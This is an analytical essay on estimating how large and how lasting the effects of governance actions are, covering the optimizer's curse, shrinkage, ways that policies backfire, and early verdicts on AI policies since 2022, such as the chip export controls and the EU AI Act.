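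With a more thorough correction, Conley and Kelly (2024) found that 2 of 30 such studies had effects significant at the 5% level. In a related paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly reports that simple checks typically cut the estimated effects in 25 studies by more than half. Conley and Kelly stress that these results don't disprove the effects, because the data are too imprecise to show whether they exist. Freitas-Groff's results are more reliable, since he compared measures that barely passed with measures that barely failed and did not rely on resemblances between places. The outcomes of similar measures on several ballots in the same year may still be correlated, which would make his estimates less precise than they look.

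### What an observer can see at the time

Judging by these studies, legal protection from the next president is a better sign that an agency will last than its size. An agency with its own staff and budget has employees who will defend it, and it costs less to keep running than to start again, but many of the agencies that Lewis found the government had ended also had staff and budgets. An office that ministers create by order can be abolished by order, just as a new president revoked the 2023 US executive order on AI in January 2025.

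Firms that have paid to comply with a rule may come to support it. In 2018, American electricity companies asked the Environmental Protection Agency to keep its limits on mercury pollution because they had already spent more than $18 billion on meeting them. In 2020 the agency withdrew part of the legal basis for the limits but left them in place. Pierson's theory predicts such support, but the evidence is mostly individual cases, and the effect depends on the type of cost. A power station that has bought a filter saves little if the rule is repealed, whereas an AI developer that pays for an audit of every new model starts saving money as soon as the rule is repealed.

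When other countries copy a rule, a repeal at home undoes only part of the effect. Brazil modelled its 2018 data protection law on the European Union's, and would still have it if the EU repealed its own. Of the signs that an effect will last, copying by other countries has the weakest evidence. Countries that copy quickly may have been about to legislate anyway, in which case the original rule made less difference. Freitas-Groff found only slight evidence that passing a policy leads to stronger versions of it, and did not study whether it spreads to other areas of policy.

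A high bar to repeal, such as a two-thirds vote, is a better-supported sign that an effect will last, since legislatures that need broad agreement to act also need it to undo what they did. Even so, Prohibition had the protection of a constitutional amendment, the highest bar to repeal in American law, and the states that ratified it in 1919 repealed it in 1933. A high bar can also prevent a useful rule from being updated, which matters more when the technology changes quickly. Treaties may stay in force for decades without anyone enforcing them.

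### Rules that technology overtakes

Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy was in force, and suggests that technology may limit a policy's effect more than politics does. AI rules are an obvious case, since some apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁶. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that pace it falls about 23-fold in three years, so a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations when the rule passed would need only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. The rule would still be in force, but developers could build equally capable models that it didn't cover.

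We can add the annual rates of the two risks. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of a policy at about 50 years, which is a loss of 1.4% a year if the rate is constant. If technology also makes the policy ineffective at a rate of q a year, the expected number of extra useful years is 1/(0.014 + q). The table also shows the result for a policy that is politically twice as durable.

| Yearly rate at which technology defeats the rule | Extra useful years, political half-life of 50 years | Extra useful years, political half-life of 100 years |
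|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72 | 144 |
| 5% | 15.7 | 17.6 |
| 15% | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 30% | 3.2 | 3.3 |

If technology makes rules obsolete at a rate of 15% a year, doubling a rule's political durability extends its life by only about three months. Anyone judging such a rule should focus on how it could become obsolete and spend little effort on the chance of repeal. Assuming constant rates is a simplification, because the referendum gap fell quickly at first and then slowly.

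How quickly a rule becomes obsolete depends on how legislators write it. A number in a statute becomes outdated fastest. A duty that refers to what a model can do lasts longer if inspectors can measure it, and the power to rewrite technical limits may last longer still. After the American export rules of October 2022, the chip maker Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and a year later officials used the same authority to change the limits. The effect of such authority depends on the officials who hold it, so how long it lasts again depends on politics.

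As with a head start, a rule's short life matters less if its first years are the most valuable, for example because it keeps dangerous software out of circulation until defences are ready.

### Institutions that AI might preserve

Advanced AI might also make some effects last far longer than any policy has. Human institutions change partly because leaders die, their successors want different things, and officials or soldiers refuse orders. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution could store many digital copies of a detailed statement of its goals and correct errors by comparing them. If each of three copies independently had a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point, the chance that at least two were wrong there would be about three in a million. AI systems that do not age could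 then carry out the goals, and the institution could consult stored copies of earlier systems to check whether later ones had drifted.

Such an institution would also need enough economic and military power to resist outsiders. If it had that power, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, it could very probably keep pursuing its goals for at least millions of years. They claim that this would be technologically feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. Even if copying preserves the text of a goal, AI systems may not interpret it as its writers meant, and rival powers may prevent any institution from becoming strong enough. Holden Karnofsky used the idea of lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on Cold Takes, he listed it among the weakest points of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

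Later work from Forethought, a research group in Oxford, considers how entrenchment might begin. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required many people's cooperation, and that AI able to replace soldiers and officials would weaken that check. William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that choices made this century could have effects that never fade. These arguments concern technology that does not yet exist, so nobody can test them against past outcomes, as Freitas-Groff did with his claims about referendums.

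A small chance of a very long-lasting effect can dominate an estimate of expected duration. Suppose a rule will probably add six useful years but has a 0.1% chance of shaping an institution that lasts a million years. Its expected duration is then about 1,006 years, or about 106 years if the chance is 0.01%. The only evidence for that chance is the argument that it exists.

Obsolescence still matters a lot because that probability depends on three steps. Somebody has to build such an institution, the rule must still have influence when they do, and its content must carry over. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance and the last a 10% chance. A rule that technology defeats at 15% a year, with the usual political losses, keeps about 44% of its effect after five years and 9% after 15. Its chance of shaping the institution is then about 0.2% if entrenchment comes in five years and about 0.04%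 if it comes in 15. Even a reliable estimate of that chance would not show that the lasting effect was good, because the rule could preserve something harmful.

A judge can report her guess about entrenchment on a separate line so that it doesn't dominate her other estimates. On the other lines, she might estimate a 70% chance that the duty to submit models for checks still changes what developers do in 2029, 30% in 2036 and 10% in 2056.

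## Correcting the estimate for error and for possible harm

When a judge estimates the effects of twenty proposals, the highest estimate is probably too high. Every estimate contains some error, and a proposal is more likely to come top if its error is in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of it, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

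In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who trusts it will be disappointed by that much on average. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but slowly. If the true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is still 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, raised that average disappointment from the 0.22 first published, after a reader led them to a mistake in their simulation.

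The more actions someone compares, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate the true effect. Suppose that 200 governance actions all had the same effect, and that each estimate was typically too high or too low by a factor of five or six. The highest of the 200 estimates would be about 100 times the true figure. So when an advocate has searched widely and found an action that looks 100 times as good as the median, the search alone could explain the result.

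### How far to pull an estimate back

Smith and Winkler's remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of its reference class, and pulls noisier estimates further. For effects that vary by large factors, the calculation works best on logarithms. It needs two numbers: σ, the spread of true effects, which is about 1.7 if the top fifth of actions produce 80% of the good, and s, the spread of the estimate's error on the same scale. If E is the estimate as a multiple of the median action's effect, then:

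1. The weight on the estimate is w = σ²/(σ² + s²).
2. The corrected median is E^w.
3. The corrected mean is E^w × e^(ws²/2). It is higher than the median because a few very large possible values raise the average.

The table applies this to an estimate of 100 times the median. The last column gives the chance that the action really does more than ten times as much good as the average action, the threshold for "very large" in the earlier base rate.

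| Typical error in the estimate | s | Weight | Corrected median | Corrected mean | Chance of a very large effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2.3 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 40 | 53 | 47% |
| Factor of 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 21 | 11% |
| Factor of 30 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 8 | 3% |
| No estimate at all | – | 0 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.4% |

With an error of 1.7, the action is worth about 21 times the median, or five times the average. With an error of 3.4, it is worth about twice the average, which is still a reason to prefer it, but a much weaker one than the original figure suggested. If the true spread of effects is narrower than 1.7, the correction should be larger. With a spread of σ = 1.3 and an error of s = 1.7, the corrected mean falls from 21 to about 9 times the median.

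To find a value for s, the judge can have two analysts estimate the same actions independently. If their answers typically differ by a factor of about 11, s is about 1.7 for each analyst, though this method misses any mistake they both make. The judge can also use past accuracy. In this model the weight equals the square of the correlation between estimates and true values, both in logarithms, so a correlation of 0.1, like that between the venture investors' scores and their returns, would imply a weight of only 0.01.

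Independent evidence increases the weight an estimate should get. If a second analyst used different evidence and also arrived at 100 times the median, with an error of 1.7, the corrected mean would rise from 21 to 35. If she used the same data and assumptions as the first, her agreement would add almost nothing.

Shrinkage matters most when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. The true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half the programmes had solid evidence, with an error of 50, and the other half were speculative, with an error of 200. The speculative programmes were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and the choice was usually wrong. An evaluator who ignored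 the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate.

Smith and Winkler's correction gave the solid estimates a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones a weight of 0.2, so a speculative programme had to look four times as good to rank equally. The evaluator then chose correctly about 75% of the time. The correction needs no extra adjustment for the number of programmes compared. In a simpler version with only solid estimates, the corrected figure for the top programme was as likely to be too low as too high.

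As titotal points out, nobody observes either spread directly, and a badly chosen correction could make the ranking worse. Errors that affect every option equally don't change the order, so a judge who treats them as independent will overcorrect. She can also correct twice for the same doubt. GiveWell already multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would count some of that doubt again.

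### Karnofsky's argument and the main reply

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argues against people who multiply several rough guesses, admit that the product is unreliable, and then act on it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high. By that reasoning, he says, someone who has made a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives should let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit.

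He illustrates the alternative with reviews. A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars should rank below one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, accounts for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. If we apply its formula to the two restaurants, the first scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky's extreme case is "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Multiplying the claimed harm by a small fixed probability, such as 0.01%, doesn't help, because the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile anyway. Suppose instead that the values of a person's possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone estimates an action's value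 at X with a standard error of X. Shrinkage then gives X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1 and falls as X grows, to about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000.

He doesn't recommend using this formula for real decisions, because the reference class and the errors are too hard to quantify. He prefers to rely on informed intuition and on conclusions that several unrelated lines of argument support. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded Anthropic, understood it to mean that maximizing expected value is a sound goal, but that calculating it is usually a poor way to make decisions.

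Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting rough estimates, but that the size of the adjustment depends on the shape of the starting distribution. He thought neither a bell curve nor a lognormal distribution was right for cases like the mugging. If values follow a bell curve, an action 1,000 standard deviations above average is practically impossible, and no realistic evidence could convince anyone that they had found one. Yet smallpox eradication shows that a public programme can do vastly more good than a typical one. Under the power law fitted earlier to the 80/20 split, about one action in 30,000 does at least 1,000 times as much good as the average, which is rare but common enough that realistic evidence could identify one.

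The result also depends on how the error grows with the claim. In Karnofsky's example, a claim ten times as large has an error ten times as large, while the spread of true values stays fixed. On a log scale with a constant error of 1.7, an estimate of 100 times the median shrinks to a median of 10, and an estimate of 10,000 shrinks to 100, so the larger claim is still worth more. It would be worth less only if the error, counted in factors of ten, grew with the claim. That is plausible for the treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, because the case for an enormous effect depends on more guesses in sequence than the case for a modest one. Advocates of such a treaty can answer Karnofsky by showing separate evidence for each step, but not by pointing to the size of the stakes.

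### When the errors are heavy-tailed

So far we have assumed that errors follow a bell curve on the log scale, which makes very large mistakes extremely rare. But real analysts sometimes use the wrong units or assume that a law covers companies it doesn't. If such blunders are common enough, the highest estimate may usually be the result of one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a theorem about this. They were studying how developers train AI models to score well on an imperfect measure of quality, but the mathematics applies to anyone who accepts only options whose estimates clear a high bar. Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and the theorem needs four conditions:

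- The error is independent of the true value.
- The true values have a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it.
- Extreme true values are rarer than extreme errors by a wide enough margin, which grows as the values become more extreme.

Under these conditions, as the bar rises without limit, the average true value of the options that clear it falls back to the average of all options, so choosing by the estimate becomes no better than choosing at random. A companion theorem covers errors that are independent of the true values and have tails thinner than any exponential curve. In that case, if the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the chosen options increases without limit as the bar rises.

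Independence between errors and true values matters even when the errors are thin-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true values follow a bell curve and errors occur only for options within one standard deviation of the average. Sufficiently high estimates then come almost entirely from these mediocre options. Something similar could happen in governance if analysts measured the effects of important laws carefully and guessed at the rest.

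Taking logarithms turns a multiplied error into an added one, so the theorem can be applied to estimates that are wrong by large factors. The pattern appears well before the limit in this invented case. Suppose 95% of estimates have an error of 1.7 in natural logarithms, and the other 5% contain a blunder and have an error of 6, a typical factor of about 400.

| Estimate, as a multiple of the median | Chance that it contains a blunder | Corrected mean |
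|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 41% | 41 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 11 |

The action with an estimate of 1,000 is the best bet, because beyond some point a higher estimate mainly raises the chance of a mistake. A commenter under the forum post *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which similarly concludes that the top performers are not the most impressive when reliability varies enough between options. The commenter worries that this applies to comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, because estimates for the research are much less certain.

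Someone who finds an estimate in the thousands should therefore look for the input that made it so large. In the earlier example of a rule that might shape an institution for a million years, that input was the 0.1% chance that it would.

If true effects have a heavier tail than the errors in estimating them, the optimizer's curse is weaker, and a very high estimate probably does belong to an exceptional action. Heavy-tailed effects justify trusting the highest estimates only if the errors are less extreme than the effects, though people who believe that governance is heavy-tailed often treat heavy tails alone as reason enough.

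### Checking again

A funder or official can also reduce the error by checking an estimate again. *The Funder's Meta-Problem* (Naguib, 2023) simulated a funder choosing among ten programmes over 15 rounds. Each programme's effect varied around a fixed average, and the funder began with one observation of each. In every round it could fund one programme and re-evaluate one.

The worst policy was to trust the first study and never re-evaluate. Of the two best policies, one used a search algorithm to plan which programme to study. The other always studied the programme with the second-highest estimate, while combining old and new evidence with a form of shrinkage. After four rounds, both had done over 20% more good than never re-evaluating, and after seven, over 30% more. They also beat policies that chose studies at random or counted only statistically significant results, but they fell well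 short of the best possible choices.

Studying the runner-up makes sense because new information about it is more likely to change the decision than new information about the programme in eighth place. A legislative team with time for one more analysis might follow the same rule. But Naguib's funder could switch programmes every round, while a legislature may vote on a subject only once in ten years. The funder's evaluations also didn't take money away from programmes. Finally, the simulated effects followed bell curves, so the simulation can't show how much re-evaluation would gain when a few programmes matter far more than the rest.

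### The negative tail

Shrinkage on a log scale can't describe harm, because negative numbers have no logarithm. A judge therefore has to estimate separately the chance that an action does harm and how large the harm would be. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, the philosophers Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that people who look for the best ways to do good have neglected the possibility of harm. The usual case for seeking out the best interventions is that they do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons given for this positive tail can also support a negative one, in which the worst interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than ineffective or mildly harmful ones.

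The factors that multiply to make a good law's effect very large also multiply the harm of a bad one. A rule that covers every developer in a large country for thirty years can do a lot of good or a lot of damage, depending on what it requires. The harmful US social programmes described earlier fit this argument.

Governments may not notice and reverse a disastrous policy, so reversals may do little to thin out the negative tail. Freitas-Groff's study of American referendums found no sign that voters change their minds in response to a policy. Harm is also hard to notice when it is something that failed to happen, such as a medicine that nobody developed. But most proposals face opponents with an interest in finding their faults before they pass, and few charity programmes get that kind of scrutiny. The size of the negative tail in governance is therefore uncertain, but there is no good reason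 to assume that it is zero.

A modest chance of harm can change how actions rank. Suppose action A would do 21 units of good if it works as intended, but has a 20% chance of backfiring, about the rate among the US social programmes. Action B would do 8 units of good with no risk of harm.

| Harm if A backfires | Expected effect of A | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | A |
| 21 units, as large as the benefit | 13 | A |
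| 42 units | 8.4 | A, barely |
| 63 units | 4.2 | B |
| 105 units | −4.2 | B, and A is worse than doing nothing |

A judge who asks only how much good A would do, and then subtracts a little for risk, will miss the last two rows.

It also matters whether the action can be undone. Suppose a review two years after A took effect would detect the harm and end the law, limiting the damage to a quarter of the 63 units. A's expected effect would then rise from 4.2 to about 14. An expiry date or a compulsory review can limit harm in this way, but it also gives opponents a chance to end a law that works.

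Estimates of harm need shrinking as well. An opponent who searches fifty clauses for the most dangerous one will probably pick one whose danger he has overestimated, for the same reason that the best-looking proposal is usually overrated. Someone who corrects only the estimates of benefit will reject too many good laws.

### How governance actions backfire

Looking for known mechanisms is a better way to estimate the chance of harm than asking whether a proposal feels risky.

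People may rush to do something before a rule forbids it. The American Endangered Species Act restricts logging where protected animals live. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina cut their pines earlier if the trees stood near colonies of the protected red-cockaded woodpecker, destroying habitat the birds might have used. A licensing law for large AI models that takes effect two years after it passes could give developers a similar reason to hurry.

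Paying people to reduce a harm can lead them to create more of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the cost of destroying the gas. In 2011 the researcher Lambert Schneider reported that some plants had produced more of the gas when they could claim credits for destroying it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

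An official seal of approval can make people careless. From 2001, American banks needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of mortgage securities with a top credit rating, compared with $4 for $100 of ordinary home loans. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's, a rating agency, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Economists disagree about how much the capital rule contributed to the crisis, but it did reward banks for relying on the ratings. Mandatory audits of AI models could make people careless in the same way if the auditors don't know how to detect the dangers that matter.

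Strict rules for new products can protect older and worse ones. A 1958 American law, the Delaney Clause, banned food additives that caused cancer in animals at any dose, including some pesticide residues. In 1987 a National Research Council committee reported that the clause could keep out new pesticides with a tiny risk while more dangerous old ones stayed on sale. Congress removed pesticides from the clause in 1996.

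Trade restrictions can strengthen foreign competitors. In 1999 the United States began to control exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons, after finding that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A European manufacturer then built satellites without restricted American parts, so China could launch them. American makers lost market share in the following years, though a slump in demand also contributed. A law that took effect in 2013 allowed looser controls. The controls may still have kept some knowledge from China, so whether they did more harm than good depends on how valuable that knowledge was.

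## Testing early verdicts on AI governance actions since 2022

Congress loosened American controls on satellite exports only after 14 years of argument about their effects. We have had far less time to judge the AI governance actions taken since 2022, but observers published verdicts on several of them at the time, and we can compare those verdicts with what has happened since.

### Choosing the sample before looking at results

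A judge can avoid favouring cases with memorable endings by using a list that somebody else drew up soon after the events. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly statistical report whose steering committee selects some of the most significant AI policy events of the previous year. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) lists 17 events for 2023, and its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 25 for 2024. This section takes its cases from those two lists.

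The lists measure attention more than effect. Eight of the 17 entries for 2023 are bills in Congress, although few such bills become law. In 2024 members proposed 221 bills on AI and Congress passed four. Seven of the 25 entries for 2024 are about money that governments promised or withdrew. Thirteen of the 42 entries concern five of the actions discussed below, and most of the other 29 have since attracted less debate.

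The rule doesn't cover 2022, because the outline of the policy chapter in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) has no list of events for that year. The nearest substitute is a year-end review by the law firm Akin Gump, *Russia, China, Semiconductors and Reimagining National Security*, which called the year's changes to American export rules "unprecedented". It covers only export controls, so it can't show that they mattered more than other AI actions of 2022. Anthropic's promise to pause development is on neither Stanford list. It is included here because the company later dropped it. Geddes warned about this kind of selection by outcome, so the promise should not count in any estimate of how long such actions last.

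### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips from Nvidia, AMD and other American designers, and of the machines that make such chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw a "significant evolution" in the government's view of export controls. Critics worried about the cost to American firms. A news summary in the Hoover Institution's *Industrial Policy & International Security* predicted that Chinese AI research would suffer, that American sellers would lose business in a market with nearly a quarter of world demand for chips, and that Beijing would look for alternatives.

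The controls are still in force, but officials have changed them almost every year. They tightened the controls in 2023, and in December 2024 they added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software. In January 2025 they extended the licence requirement to the whole world. That May, days before it was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the extension, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The administration did not formally replace the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere.

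The administration also relaxed the core of the policy. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The Commerce Department then began to judge each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 H200s and similar chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Many never arrived because Beijing restricts imports of the H200 to encourage the use of Chinese chips. About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping them.

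On 19 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again by requiring overseas companies to get a licence before leasing large amounts of advanced Nvidia computing power to Chinese firms. A forecaster in 2022 would therefore have been right to predict that the controls would still exist in 2026, but wrong to predict that Washington would keep refusing to sell chips as good as the H200.

Researchers disagree about whether the controls slowed Chinese developers, and the evidence that they did is mostly about computing power. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from another Washington think tank, says the controls have put China at a "large and growing deficit in computing power". *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had 5.3% of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025 and would have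 2.2% in 2027. David Feith, a former American official who favours strict controls, told Congress in 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He credits the controls with a significant part of that gap, but Nvidia was far ahead before 2022, so some of the gap would exist without them.

The evidence on the other side is mostly about what Chinese developers achieved with more limited hardware. China's DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as part of a wider adjustment, in which Chinese developers turned to models that need less computing power and users can run and adapt themselves. The researcher Kyle Chan made a similar point in testimony to Congress in 2026, and added that China was trying to build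 nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. But a company that loses its foreign suppliers has to spend more on research just to replace what it used to buy, and its patents don't show how good the replacement is. The study also covered only chip companies, whereas the controls were meant to hold back AI.

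Smuggling makes the effect harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated that about 660,000 chips, or roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that smuggled chips provide about 22% of China's AI computing power and chips rented abroad another 24%.

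Without these two channels, and with nothing to replace them, Chinese developers would have had 54% of the computing power they did have. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, as Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024, then by a rough calculation it would take about seven months of progress to make up the difference (8 × log₂(1/0.54)). That is slightly more than the American lead in AI models, which Mint puts at about six months. But developers use some of their chips to run existing products, and can't always trade computing power for better algorithms, so the true delay could be much shorter.

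The two sides are partly measuring different things. Chinese developers can have far less computing power and still release models that are only months behind. Some also train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation), which narrows the gap in models without closing the gap in chips. The controls have very probably reduced the amount of advanced computing power in China, but nobody has a good estimate of how large the American lead in models would be without them.

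Beijing did look for alternatives, which was the third of the 2022 predictions. In May 2024 it launched a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But the fund was the third phase of a programme that began in 2014, so it can be only partly a response to the controls.

### President Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of its 63 pages were instructions for government departments to write guidance, standards or reports. The one part binding on companies required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Stanford HAI called the order "the most notable AI policy initiative in the United States that year". TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023) put it first of the three, but warned that its effect "will depend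 on how stridently it is implemented". Boston Global Forum's *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* forecast that departments would carry out many of its instructions in 2024.

That forecast was correct. In July 2024 the White House reported that agencies had finished every task due within 270 days on time. The Commerce Department also proposed a rule that would have required regular reports from developers, but never finalized it.

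Republican critics said Biden's order would hold back innovation, and the party's July 2024 platform promised to repeal it. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, just under 15 months after it was signed. Three days later he signed another order telling officials to review and undo what their predecessors had done under Biden's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the new order among the events of 2025.

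This risk was foreseeable by July 2024. One of the two main parties had publicly said it intended to revoke the order, and polls showed a close election, so a reasonable forecaster would have given the order roughly an even chance of surviving the following January. The early praise and the careful warning about implementation were both accurate, but neither addressed how long the order would last.

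Some effects of Biden's order survived. It had required each large agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and the Trump administration kept those posts in its own guidance of April 2025. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that the government set up the US AI Safety Institute the day after Biden signed the order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but did not close it.

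### The Bletchley summit and the safety institutes

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a meeting convened by the British government at Bletchley Park. Stanford HAI described the declaration as "a significant global agreement on AI safety", but also reported that reactions were mixed, since some experts wanted more ambitious measures. More than 100 unions and civil society groups complained in an open letter that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

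The declaration created no enforceable duties, so the best place to look for any effect is the institutions and agreements that developed around it. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network of safety institutes. Its ten founding members met in San Francisco that November and announced more than $11 million for research. The diplomatic agreement weakened sooner. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American and British governments refused to sign the final statement. That same month, ministers renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime and national security.

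The institutes have produced some results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known technique could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its security work well, but it is unlikely to have invented flaws in its own product.

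It is harder to say how much of this the summit caused. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce had already arranged early access to companies' models before the delegates arrived, and ministers later turned it into the institute. The summit probably mattered more in countries that founded institutes later. Japan, Canada and South Korea might not have founded theirs in 2024 without a meeting at which their ministers had to report progress. Even without the institutes, private evaluators and the companies' own testers would have found some of the flaws.

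### The EU AI Act

European negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. The American law firm Gibson Dunn predicted in its *Artificial Intelligence Review and Outlook* (2024) that the law would have "sweeping consequences far beyond EU borders". Companies objected to the cost and complexity of the rules, and human rights groups objected to the exceptions for police and border agencies.

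The law takes effect in stages. Its bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The most extensive duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay, and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Legislators then postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of these duties were due to start. It also extended the law by adding new bans, including one on AI-generated intimate imagery.

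The best evidence of an effect so far comes from the EU's duties on general-purpose models. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others signed a code of practice on how to comply with these duties, while Meta refused. The four named signatories had already promised at Seoul to publish their safety policies, so the code may have changed their behavior less than their signatures suggest. The main difference from the Seoul promises is that European regulators can ask for evidence and impose fines.

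There is little evidence that the EU's AI Act has had consequences outside Europe. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 with extra duties for "high-impact" systems, which resembles the European approach, but Korean legislators had been working on their own bills before the EU reached its deal. Until December 2027, nobody can use the effects of the AI Act's high-risk duties to test the claim that it is a landmark.

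### The veto of California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their largest models for the risk of catastrophe, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers whose models did serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Stanford HAI wrote that the bill "would have set a national precedent for AI regulation", because so many leading AI companies are based in California. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Opponents said the bill would stifle development, especially of models that anyone can download and modify. Newsom argued that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for harmless purposes.

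The setback was partly temporary. Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener used their report in drafting a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

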